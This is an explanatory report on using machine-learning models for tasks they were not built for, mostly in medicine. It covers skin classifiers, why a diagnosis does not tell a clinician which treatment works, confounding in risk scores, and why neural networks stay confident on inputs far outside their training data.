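# Using an AI model for a task it was not built for: unfounded outputs and the limits of abstention

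## What it means to use a model outside its task

A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from examples to turn one kind of input into one kind of output, such as a photograph into the name of a disease. Deployment mismatch means using a model for a task other than the one its makers built and tested it for. Many examples come from medicine, because recognising a disease is closely tied to deciding what to do next.

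Suppose a company trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, to label photographs of skin as eczema, psoriasis or ringworm. A general practitioner who is unsure about a patient's rash photographs it, and the classifier returns "eczema, 94%". The doctor takes the 94% as support for a steroid cream and prescribes one. But the model's training data held no record of which patients used a cream or who got better. The prescription may well be right, but the support for it comes from what doctors already know about treating eczema, and the model has contributed only the name of the disease.

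### What fixes a model's task

*A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (Zhuang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) defines a domain as the set of possible inputs together with how often each kind of input occurs. It defines a task as a set of labels and a function from inputs to labels, which the model has to learn from examples. For many classifiers, that function produces a list of conditional probabilities, written P(y|x), which give how probable each label y is for a given photograph x.

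This specifies the training inputs, the possible answers and the quantity the model predicts. It leaves out the decision the model was tested for, which matters just as much because outputs that are good enough for one decision can be too poor for another.

DERM, a skin cancer tool from the company Skin Analytics, is one example. *The technologies*, part of an assessment by NICE, which advises the health service in England, describes how it works. A member of staff photographs a suspicious lesion through a magnifying lens on a smartphone, and DERM returns one of seven labels: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, two kinds of pre-cancer, atypical mole or benign. If a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM returns the more severe one. A benign label takes the patient off the urgent cancer pathway. After a cancer or pre-cancer label, a dermatologist reviews the case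 and decides how to manage it.

In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Marsden, Kemos and colleagues tested DERM at a London hospital between 2020 and 2021. Several of them work for Skin Analytics. They mainly wanted to know whether DERM could identify lesions that needed no biopsy or urgent appointment. In the larger phase of the trial, one setting of DERM correctly cleared 85.1% of 544 benign and pre-cancerous lesions, compared with 71.3% for dermatologists who judged from photographs. Over the whole trial, DERM detected cancers about as well as the dermatologists did.

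The trial also included 46 laboratory-confirmed basal cell carcinomas. DERM labelled 31 correctly, 11 as melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, and 4 as pre-cancerous or benign. The 11 wrong labels do no harm to the referral decision, because the patient has cancer and the tool flagged cancer. The trial therefore counted them as successes, for a total of 42 out of 46, or 91%. A doctor who chose a treatment by the label would have had the right cancer in 31 cases, or 67%. The rule of returning the more severe label makes sense for referral, but it makes the label a worse guide to any decision that depends on which cancer the patient has.

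### Three changes that are easy to confuse

When a model meets conditions that its makers did not plan for, at least three different things may have changed.

The input can change while the question and the list of possible answers stay the same. Researchers call this input shift or covariate shift. It happens, for example, when the clinic buys a cheaper phone or its patients have darker skin than the people in the training photographs. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a vision system used at night, when the objects are familiar but performance is likely to drop. The DERM trial limited such shift by excluding lesions of 15 millimetres or more, lesions under nails or on hairy skin, and lesions with visible scars or tattoos, so it provides no evidence about performance on those lesions.

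The true answer may also be missing from the list. For example, a patient may have scabies when the classifier can return only eczema, psoriasis or ringworm. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this semantic shift and hold that the model should make no prediction in such cases. Most models instead rely on the closed-world assumption that the cases they receive in use will come from the same distribution as the training data. That assumption is hard to maintain for skin disease. *Evaluation of Various Open-Set Medical Imaging Tasks with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that hundreds of skin conditions exist, while the largest public dataset at the time covered eight.

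Training a model to recognize more disorders helps, up to a point. AIhub's *Deep learning could help medical professionals diagnose skin diseases* (2020) reports that a Korean team trained a classifier on 220,680 images of 174 disorders. The team still warned that such a system cannot interpret images of a kind it never learned. For example, a model trained only to tell melanoma from ordinary moles cannot give a correct answer for a bruise under a nail.

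Input shift and missing answers can occur separately or together, as when the clinic photographs scabies with a bad camera. This report is mainly about a different case, a new question about the same input. In the opening example, the photograph may look exactly like the training photographs, and the classifier may be right that the patient has eczema. But the model estimates which disease is present, while the doctor wants to know which treatment will help, a question of cause and effect that knowing the disease does not settle. In Zhuang and colleagues' terms, the domain is the same and the task is different.

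Methods for detecting missing answers would not catch this case, though formally it could perhaps be treated as one, with "steroid cream" as the label that the list lacks. These methods look for photographs that belong to none of the known classes, and this photograph belongs to one. Yang and colleagues bring five families of detection methods into a single framework, and all five look for unusual examples. The doctor's new question does not change the photograph, so a method that examines only the photograph cannot detect that the question is new.

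The Korean classifier also shows that a model's task can include treatment. Its makers had it suggest treatment options as well as diagnoses, and they studied how well doctors chose treatments with its help. That evidence is relevant to the doctor's question, whether or not it is strong enough.

### Where the 94% comes from

A percentage on a screen looks like a measure of how much the model knows. The arithmetic behind it is narrower than that. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) sets out the usual steps. The network reduces the image to a set of numerical features, and its last layer combines these into one score, called a logit, for each class on the list. A function called softmax then converts the scores z into probabilities p:

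p(class i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z, and K is the number of classes. Suppose the photograph gets a score of 4 for eczema, 1 for psoriasis and 0 for ringworm.

| Class | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 4 | 54.6 | 93.6% |
| Psoriasis | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7% |
| Ringworm | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7% |
| Sum | | 58.3 | 100% |

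Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one, whatever the photograph shows. If the patient has scabies, the correct probability for each of the three diseases is zero, but the formula must still divide a total of one among them.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. It depends only on the differences between them, so scores of −6, −9 and −10 give exactly the same percentages as 4, 1 and 0. The 94% therefore reflects how far eczema's score is above those of psoriasis and ringworm. It is best read as the probability the model assigns to eczema, assuming the answer is one of these three.

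For a patient with scabies, the formula could give each disease a figure close to a third, which would at least alert the doctor. In practice, however, models often assign unknown classes to a known one with high confidence, as Yang and colleagues note and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also warns.

A designer can add a fourth output for "none of these" and train the network to use it. Because the probabilities must sum to one, a high probability for the extra class lowers all the others. With a score of 6 for "none of these", eczema would fall from 94% to about 12%. This gives the network the answer it lacked, provided it has learned when to give the extra class a high score. It doesn't help with the doctor's question about treatment, because the rash is eczema, so "none of these" ought to get a low score and eczema would stay near 94%.

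### Intended use, calibration and abstention

A tool's intended use is the purpose, users and patients for which its maker states that it designed and tested the tool. It is the closest thing to a written record of the model's task. NICE relied on intended use when its committee considered a second skin tool, Moleanalyzer pro, alongside DERM. The committee wanted tools that sort urgent referrals. Moleanalyzer pro also assesses skin lesions, but its stated purpose is to help a doctor decide whether to biopsy a pigmented lesion, so the committee left it out of the assessment.

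Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among 100 photographs that a well-calibrated classifier labels "eczema, 94%", about 94 show eczema. Calibration depends on the population as well as the model, so it may not hold in a new setting. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, which describes a system for monitoring heart patients, warns that a model with good calibration on records from a Boston hospital can become severely miscalibrated at another site. The patients may be sicker, or the events the model predicts may be more or less common. Staff at the new hospital may also intervene earlier, so the same readings lead to fewer emergencies.

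Calibration is also specific to a question. If the skin classifier is perfectly calibrated in this clinic, 94% is the right figure for the chance of eczema, but it is not an estimate of the chance that the cream will work. A reader who treats it as one makes an error that better calibration would not correct.

Abstention means giving no answer, or saying that the question cannot be answered. Yang and colleagues give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and should reject it rather than label it as a dish. A plain softmax classifier cannot abstain, so designers add that option, for instance by withholding any answer whose top probability falls below a threshold. In the clinic, a threshold of 90% would let "eczema, 94%" through, which is correct for a model built to name the disease. The doctor takes the unfounded step, from the name to the cream, after the model has finished.

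### When the question is part of the input

Some of these distinctions are less clear for language models, the systems behind chatbots. The skin classifier always answers the same question, but a language model receives the question as text with the rest of its input, so a user can describe a rash, ask which disease it is, and then ask the same model which drug to give. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes a task-specific system as one built for a single defined task, and a general-purpose model as one that users can apply to very different tasks by changing the prompt.

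The possible answers are open-ended too. A language model also uses softmax, but over the next word or piece of a word, and by repeating that step it can produce any text, including "scabies" or "I cannot tell from this description". It therefore needs no extra component to abstain, but it may not abstain when it should. A phrase such as "I am 94% sure" is also generated text and need not match any probability inside the model.

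Deployment mismatch can occur even with a language model built to take any question, because accepting a question is different from having passed a test on it. The model's training text includes a great deal about treatments, so its advice on a cream can have a basis that the skin classifier's output lacks. But because its inputs and answers are both open-ended, its task is defined mostly by what people have tested it on and what its maker states about its use.

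Those statements are hard to write for a general model, according to *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models in Health* (2025), and users do not always follow them. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the public increasingly uses general-purpose language models for decisions about health, even though the models carry statements against use for clinical decisions. Regulators are still working out how to test such systems. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comment on medical devices that use generative AI. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) explains that, unlike conventional software, these devices can accept open-ended requests, perform several tasks and respond differently to similar inputs.

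### An early case: MYCIN and cholera

The problem is older than language models. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It used hand-written rules, each pairing a pattern to match with an action to take. Doctors answered its questions about the patient, the suspected bacteria and the laboratory results, and it recommended a course of antibiotics. The computer scientist John McCarthy reported in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that when doctors used MYCIN as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists.

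McCarthy then described what happens if a user tells MYCIN that the patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. The program recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were up, because the diarrhoea would go untreated. The recommendation is a sound answer to the question of which antibiotic kills the organism, but the doctor needs to know how to keep the patient alive, and MYCIN could not represent that question. Its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death.

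The example comes from a lecture and involves no real patient, and MYCIN had not gone into routine use. It also involves more than a new question, since MYCIN did not cover infections of the gut. Still, it distinguishes an input the system does not recognize from a question it was not built to answer. MYCIN had a crude form of abstention: if a user typed the name of a bacterium that was not in its database, it returned "unrecognized response". Cholera passed this check because the organism was in the database.

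McCarthy expected the physician to notice the gap and look elsewhere for how to treat the diarrhoea. In the discussion after the lecture, he said that the physician "is supposed to supply the common sense" and left open whether MYCIN needed any of its own. Relying on the physician is reasonable for cholera, because doctors know that the fluid loss is what kills. It protects the patient with the rash less, because that patient's doctor used the classifier after being unsure what the rash was.

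## Why a diagnosis or risk score does not say which treatment works

The doctor with the photograph of a rash wants to know whether a steroid cream will help this patient. Medical records more readily show how often patients like this one got better. These two questions can have quite different answers, because doctors had reasons for choosing which patients in those records got the cream.

An outcome prediction model estimates P(Y|X), the chance of outcome Y among patients with features X. The outcome might be clear skin after four weeks or death within six months. This is a conditional probability, like those a classifier produces. Choosing a treatment requires P(Y|X, do(T)), the chance of the outcome if doctors gave treatment T to all patients with features X, including those who would otherwise have gone without it. The word "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality,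 marks an action. Without it, P(Y|X, T) describes only the patients who happened to get T. A prediction under interventions is an estimate of P(Y|X, do(T)) for each treatment the doctor and patient are considering.

An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose a clinic has records of 200 patients with eczema, 100 mild cases and 100 severe. Doctors gave the cream to 80 of the patients with severe eczema and 20 of those with mild eczema.

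| Skin clear after four weeks | With cream | Without cream |
|---|---|---|
| Mild eczema | 16 of 20 (80%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Severe eczema | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All patients | 56 of 100 (56%) | 62 of 100 (62%) |

The cream helped mild and severe cases alike, yet the patients who used it did worse overall, because most of them had severe eczema to begin with. This is confounding: a common cause of treatment and outcome, here severity, makes their association misleading about the treatment's effect. If all 200 patients had used the cream, 80% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe ones would have cleared, or 65% in all. If nobody had used it, the figure would have been 50%. So the cream adds 15 percentage points, while the raw comparison makes it look as if it costs six. (This assumes that treated and untreated patients differed in nothing else that matters.)

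### Three ways of handling past treatment

Most medical records include some patients who received the treatment, so developers who build a model from them have to decide how to handle it. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) examines three common choices: entering treatment as a predictor, keeping only patients who did or did not get it, and ignoring it. With the eczema records and no column for severity, a model with treatment as a predictor would return 56% with the cream and 62% without. A model built on untreated patients would return 62%, and one that ignored the cream would return 59%. None of these models would return the 65% or the 50% that the doctor needs.

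Changing the treatment entry in a risk model does not show how changing the treatment would affect the patient. PREDICT, a model built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over five years and includes blood-pressure drugs among its predictors. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes these drugs, and got a risk of 11%. When they changed only the drug entry to "no", the risk fell to 8%. This difference is not a reason for her to stop taking the drugs. Doctors probably prescribed them because of earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which also raised the patients' risk, and the model has no data on those episodes.

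Adding more predictors would help if they captured the missing history, but some predictors make the problem worse. Researchers using OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing British primary care records, modelled deaths from covid-19 among more than 17 million adults. With the other predictors in the model, current smokers had a lower risk of dying than non-smokers. The researchers warned against interpreting this as a causal effect. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers at first took it to mean that smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

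The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so it compared smokers with non-smokers whose lungs were equally healthy or unhealthy. That comparison leaves out the harm smoking does through the lungs. It may also be misleading because people who have lung disease without ever having smoked are more likely to have some other susceptibility, perhaps genetic, that could also make covid-19 more deadly. Among people with lung disease, non-smokers would then look worse off for reasons unrelated to not smoking. Statisticians call this collider bias. It can also arise from the way people enter a dataset, for instance when healthy volunteers and people with symptoms are both more likely than average to use a health app.

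Switching the treatment input in a risk model can be trusted to show the treatment's effect only if the other predictors account for all the confounding, none of them is a consequence of the treatment, and the selection of patients has not created a false association. Developers usually choose predictors because they improve accuracy, which gives no particular reason to expect these conditions to hold.

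Using only untreated patients to build the model removes the treatment setting that users could misuse, but doesn't solve the problem, because these are still the patients whose doctors saw no need to treat them. For the woman in the PREDICT example, van Geloven and colleagues expect that such a model would still give a risk of about 8%. Excluding everyone who starts treatment later adds a further bias, because people who fall ill or die early have had less time to start.

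The opposite restriction occurs in intensive care, in models for extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a form of life support in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. Pladet, Barten and colleagues (2023), in *Prognostic models for mortality risk in patients requiring ECMO*, reviewed 58 models from 46 articles, all built only on patients who had received ECMO. Van Geloven and colleagues, who count each model as a study, found that 11 of the 58 had the stated aim of helping doctors decide whether to start ECMO. Suppose such a model gives two patients the same 40% chance of survival on ECMO. Without ECMO, one might have a 35% chance and the other 5%. The second patient has far more to gain, but the model cannot show this because it was built without data on untreated patients.

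*Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe acute respiratory distress syndrome in adult patients* provides the missing comparison, at least as an average. It pools two randomised trials with 429 patients, in which 37% of those assigned to ECMO died, compared with 48% of those assigned to conventional ventilation. This is evidence for using ECMO in patients like those in the trials, but it doesn't show which of them benefit most.

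Some of the same reviewers think an untreated comparison is not always necessary. In *Clinical decision support for ExtraCorporeal Membrane Oxygenation*, Pladet, Luijken and colleagues (2023) point out that doctors often start ECMO to save a life, so estimating the risk of death without it may be of little use to them. They think a model of mortality under current practice could still support the decision, but that a model for choosing who gets ECMO needs data on people who did not get it.

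A model that ignores treatment altogether predicts what van Geloven and colleagues call risk under current care. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one of the systems learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The data did show this pattern, because patients with asthma who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the care that made their risk low.

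The project team noticed this because they could read that system's rules. The most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern, and the team decided not to use them on patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody could see. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 14,199 of these patients, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect the same explanation, that such patients get earlier or more aggressive care. The project team caught the error before any trial, but the case shows how easily ordinary hospital data produce it.

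In the lecture slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they will actually receive, and for that purpose the low predicted risk of death for patients with asthma is correct. Using a model for the wrong purpose is a practical concern because hospitals do put existing scores to new uses.

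A milder version of this problem affects QRISK3, which estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and helps British general practitioners decide whether to offer statins. Its developers ignored statins started during follow-up. A patient may therefore score low partly because similar patients later took statins, so a low score does not guarantee a low risk without them. The score's predictions also depend on treatment patterns staying the same, and doctors change those patterns when they act on the score.

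### Training on past prescriptions

Another idea is to train a model to predict prescriptions. Such a model estimates P(T|X), the probability that a doctor would give treatment T to a patient with characteristics X. If doctors prescribed well, copying them may be useful, for instance where specialists are scarce. But we can't tell from prescription records alone which decisions were good.

Adding outcome data helps less than one might expect. *Precision medicine in sepsis* (Martin-Loeches and Zhang, 2026) reviews treatment selection for sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection, and discusses the AI Clinician. Its developers applied reinforcement learning, which searches for the actions followed by the best long-run results, to records of past patients. The system generated dose recommendations for intravenous fluids and for vasopressors, drugs that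 raise blood pressure. Mortality was lower among patients whose doctors had happened to give doses close to the recommendations.

Martin-Loeches and Zhang note that this does not show that following the suggestions would save lives. Doctors may depart from the usual dose because a patient is deteriorating in ways the records capture poorly, and such patients die more often whatever the dose. The AI Clinician took account of what happened to patients after treatment, but its data covered only the doses doctors chose for particular patients. Its suggestions can therefore credit or blame a drug for outcomes that reflect the doctors' reasons for choosing the dose. Martin-Loeches and Zhang want causal evaluation of any such recommendation, preferably through randomised comparisons.

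### A harmful model with a better accuracy score

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that checking a model's accuracy after deployment can be a very poor way for a hospital to detect that the model is harmful. They measure accuracy by the AUC, or area under the curve. For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

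Their motivating case concerns palliative radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The following numbers are invented to illustrate it. A hospital first treats all its patients, 100 with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 70% survive six months. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive that long with treatment, but only 30% would without it. Researchers train a model on these records, and it correctly predicts survival rates of 70% for slow-growing tumours and 50% for fast-growing ones. To spare patients the side effects of treatment that seems futile, the hospital then gives radiotherapy only to those with a predicted survival rate above 60%.

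| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours, survivors | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast tumours, survivors | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| All survivors | 120 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

At the start, 120 patients survived and 80 died, which gives 9,600 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. In 3,500 of them (70 × 50), the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one, so the model ranked them correctly. In another 4,600, both had the same type of tumour, and these ties count as half, or 2,300. The AUC is therefore 5,800 / 9,600, or about 0.60. After the change, there are 100 survivors and 100 deaths, with 4,900 correct pairs and 4,200 ties, so the AUC is 7,000 / 10,000, or 0.70. The AUC rose because survival among patients with fast tumours fell by 20 percentage points. The model had predicted that these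 patients would do worse than the others, and withholding treatment made the difference larger.

The proof covers a simple setting in which treatment, outcome and the patient feature that the model uses are all yes-or-no variables. Before deployment, the hospital treats either everyone or no one. Afterwards, treatment depends on the model's prediction, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital treats those with the better predicted outcome, no outcome is certain in either group, and the treatment harms neither group, then the AUC cannot fall. Even then, patients are harmed if the new rule withdraws a treatment that was helping them. None of these conditions involves the model's accuracy on the historical records, so high accuracy before deployment does not protect patients from this harm.

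A model's accuracy can also fall when its use helps patients. In another invented case, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks when nobody gets a preventive drug. A hospital then gives the drug to the patients the model rates as high-risk, and their heart attacks fall to 25. The model's AUC drops from about 0.62 to 0.54 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. If the hospital withdrew the model because of this drop and stopped giving the drug, 15 more high-risk patients would have heart attacks.

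Calibration gives a better warning. In the tumour example, the model predicts 50% survival for fast-growing tumours, and the hospital now observes 30%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the historical data can stay calibrated after deployment only if the new policy changes no one's treatment, or changes it only where the treatment has no effect. Useful and harmful models should therefore both lose their calibration. Whether outcomes improved or worsened gives some indication of which kind a model is, but other changes at the hospital can also affect outcomes. Retraining the model to predict 30% would restore its calibration but leave the patients untreated.

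These results come from mathematics and simulation, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. Real hospitals seldom treat everyone or no one, and extending the results to mixed policies is future work. The simulations suggest that the effect does not require unusual conditions, since it appeared with moderate treatment effects and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Some patients are also already treated less because of a poor score. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a bad prognosis from overtreatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises the related worry that when doctors withdraw treatment as futile, the patient's death seems to confirm their judgement, and a model that learns from such deaths will repeat it. The paper suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced.

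### When predicting the diagnosis is enough

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, the biomedical informatician Ian Simpson judged the problem less acute for diagnostic tools than for tools that predict outcomes, because doctors would probably make the decisions that follow a diagnosis as they do now. Treatment also cannot change which disease a patient had on arrival, such as whether a rash was eczema.

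Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, give the argument a general form. A policymaker in a drought who is considering a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who sees clouds and is considering an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, because umbrellas have no effect on the weather. With T for the decision, Y for the uncertain outcome and π for the payoff, the value of a small change in the decision is

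dπ/dT = ∂π/∂T + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂T)

The term ∂π/∂T is the direct benefit of the decision. For an umbrella, this benefit depends on how much it rains, so estimating it requires a prediction of the rainfall, Y. The product that follows is the benefit of changing Y, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. Carrying an umbrella does not change the rainfall, so ∂Y/∂T is zero and the decision requires only the prediction.

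Their medical example is hip and knee replacement, which is painful at first and benefits patients only if they live long enough. They took 98,090 operations on Medicare patients in the United States and predicted who would die between one and twelve months afterwards. Overall, 4.2% of patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. In their simulation, giving that tenth's operations to eligible patients at lower risk would avert 10,512 futile procedures a year, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

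Like the ECMO models, this one used only patients who had received the treatment. But a new hip is supposed to relieve pain, whereas ECMO exists to prevent death. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month, which the operation itself might have caused. They also checked whether the patients at highest risk might benefit most, and found that signs of need, such as visits for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted risk. The example therefore relies on causal knowledge from outside the model, namely that the surgery works and has little effect on later survival.

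A diagnosis can support a treatment in the same way. For the rash, the calculation would be

P(clears | photo, do(cream)) = sum over diseases d of P(d | photo) × P(clears | d, do(cream))

The classifier gives the chance of each disease, and trials of the cream give the chance that each disease clears with it. *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making* applies this logic to antibiotics, weighing the benefit of treating a bacterial infection against the drawbacks of every prescription and looking for rules that treat as many infections with fewer drugs. This seems right where the effect of treatment is well known and the diagnosis is the main uncertainty, and a better classifier should then lead to better treatment. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculate that algorithms in medicine and several other fields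 can bring large benefits while paying for themselves. They conclude that this supports more development and careful evaluation, but they do not recommend that governments scale up these particular systems.

A risk score can also guide treatment if the treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. A drug that cuts risk by a quarter takes one patient from 20% to 15% and another from 4% to 3%, so the high-risk patient's risk falls by five times as many percentage points. Offering preventive drugs by risk is therefore sensible, but it requires knowing each patient's risk without the drug, which a score like QRISK3 only approximates. The proportional reduction must also be roughly the same for everyone. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' motivating example, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so ranking patients by expected survival selects the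 wrong ones for treatment.

The formula for the rash also assumes, often wrongly, that nothing about the patient except the disease affects the response to the cream. In the invented records, the benefit was 10 points for mild eczema and 20 for severe, though both had the same label. The patient may also be allergic to an ingredient or take another drug that rules the treatment out, and neither would show in a photograph. Even a classifier that always identified the disease correctly would not show how severe it was or whether the patient could use the cream. Researchers have measured a similar gap between diagnosis and treatment in language models.

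For decades, researchers tested drugs that act on the body's response to infection in broad groups of sepsis patients. Most of the trials found no benefit, possibly because patients with the same diagnosis need different drugs. Martin-Loeches and Zhang describe a recent trial, ImmunoSep, that used patients' blood markers to choose between two immune therapies. Among 276 patients, 35.1% of those treated and 17.9% of those on placebo met the trial's threshold for improved organ function, but deaths within 28 days did not differ significantly. Martin-Loeches and Zhang distinguish prognostic information, which estimates how a patient will fare under standard care, from predictive information, which estimates how a treatment's benefit varies between patients. A marker can therefore give an accurate prognosis without helping to choose a drug.

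Patients' preferences are also missing, and no medical data would supply them. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *From algorithms to action*, observe that two patients with identical predicted outcomes may reasonably choose different treatments if one cares more about living longer and the other about avoiding discomfort. A model can predict what would happen to each patient under each option, but the choice also depends on what the patient values.

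### What would support treatment advice

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial of the treatment. If a coin toss decides who gets the cream, each group has about the same number of severe cases, and the results come out close to the true 65% and 50% even if nobody measures severity. However, single trials are generally too small to estimate the effect for every combination of patient characteristics, and their entry criteria exclude many of the patients doctors see.

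Researchers can also test the model itself in a cluster randomised trial, in which some groups of clinicians are randomly given access to the model and others are not, and compare how the patients fare. This would have exposed the harm in the tumour example, since survival would have been lower where doctors used the model. A cheaper option, which van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues also describe, is to reuse an existing randomised trial of the treatment. The analyst selects the patients whose assigned treatment matches what the model would have recommended and averages their outcomes. This estimates how well patients would do if doctors always followed the model's recommendations, which they may not.

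Without a suitable trial, developers can try to make a prediction under interventions from ordinary records. They must explicitly assume that the data include every important common cause of treatment and outcome. For the eczema records, recording severity would be enough. The developer would estimate the clearance rate with cream separately for mild and severe cases, then average over the whole clinic, which gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. If nobody recorded severity, this calculation is impossible, even with a larger dataset or a more powerful model. The data must also include treated and untreated patients of each kind, a condition the ECMO data do not meet at all.

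Researchers draw such assumptions as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, so that others can criticise them. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues give the example of surgery versus radiotherapy for early lung cancer. Age affects both the choice of treatment and survival, so the analysis must adjust for it. A genetic variant that affects survival but was unknown to the doctors when they chose the treatment is not a confounder, though it may help show who benefits. A surgeon looking at the diagram might object that frailty also influences the choice. The developers would then have to find data on frailty or estimate how much leaving it out could change the result. There are specialised methods for dealing with a missing confounder, but they require their own assumptions.

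Checking these predictions is harder than checking ordinary ones, because each patient reveals the outcome of only one treatment. Trials that randomise individual patients are the best test, since the standard accuracy measures apply to each treatment group. A cluster trial tests whether access to the model improves care on average, and cannot by itself confirm the prediction for a given patient. Its advantage for developers is that it can test a model however they built it. Where such a trial is cheap and ethical, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues accept that an ordinary outcome prediction model may suffice, as long as the trial comes before deployment.

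## Why models stay confident outside their task, and how far this can be detected

When a doctor uses a common neural network outside its task, the network often gives no warning, such as an unusually low confidence figure. For some inputs, its confidence even rises as they get further from the training data. Researchers have developed many scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These scores detect a good share of unfamiliar photographs, but fewer of the ones that resemble the training data.

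### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a large family, make predictions with near-total confidence on inputs far enough from the training data. A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

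For a given input, each unit is therefore either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so the score for class k is a linear function of the input, v_k · x + a_k. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so they divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own values of v and a.

Multiplying all the numbers in an input x by a growing factor α moves the input outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line eventually reaches one that it never leaves. From then on, every class score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the score with the highest rate and the others keeps growing, and softmax, which depends only on the gaps between scores, gives that class a probability that approaches 100%.

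The eczema classifier's scores of 4, 1 and 0 can illustrate this, if the constants a_k are zero and the photograph already lies in its final region:

| Factor α | Eczema | Psoriasis | Ringworm | Probability of eczema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 93.6% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 99.99% |

The model has gained no evidence of eczema between the first row and the last. The input has only become more extreme.

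The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes share the same v in the final region. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever violate this condition. A more serious restriction is that inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to photographs.

Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. They then forced the scaled images back into the valid range of brightness. On all four datasets, at least 98.7% of these images still got a confidence above 95%.

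A threshold on confidence can't catch such inputs, and neither can dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way of making a network less confident. A radial basis function network behaves differently because each unit responds to how close the input is to a training example. Far from all the examples, every unit's output is close to zero, so the class scores are nearly equal and each class gets about the same probability.

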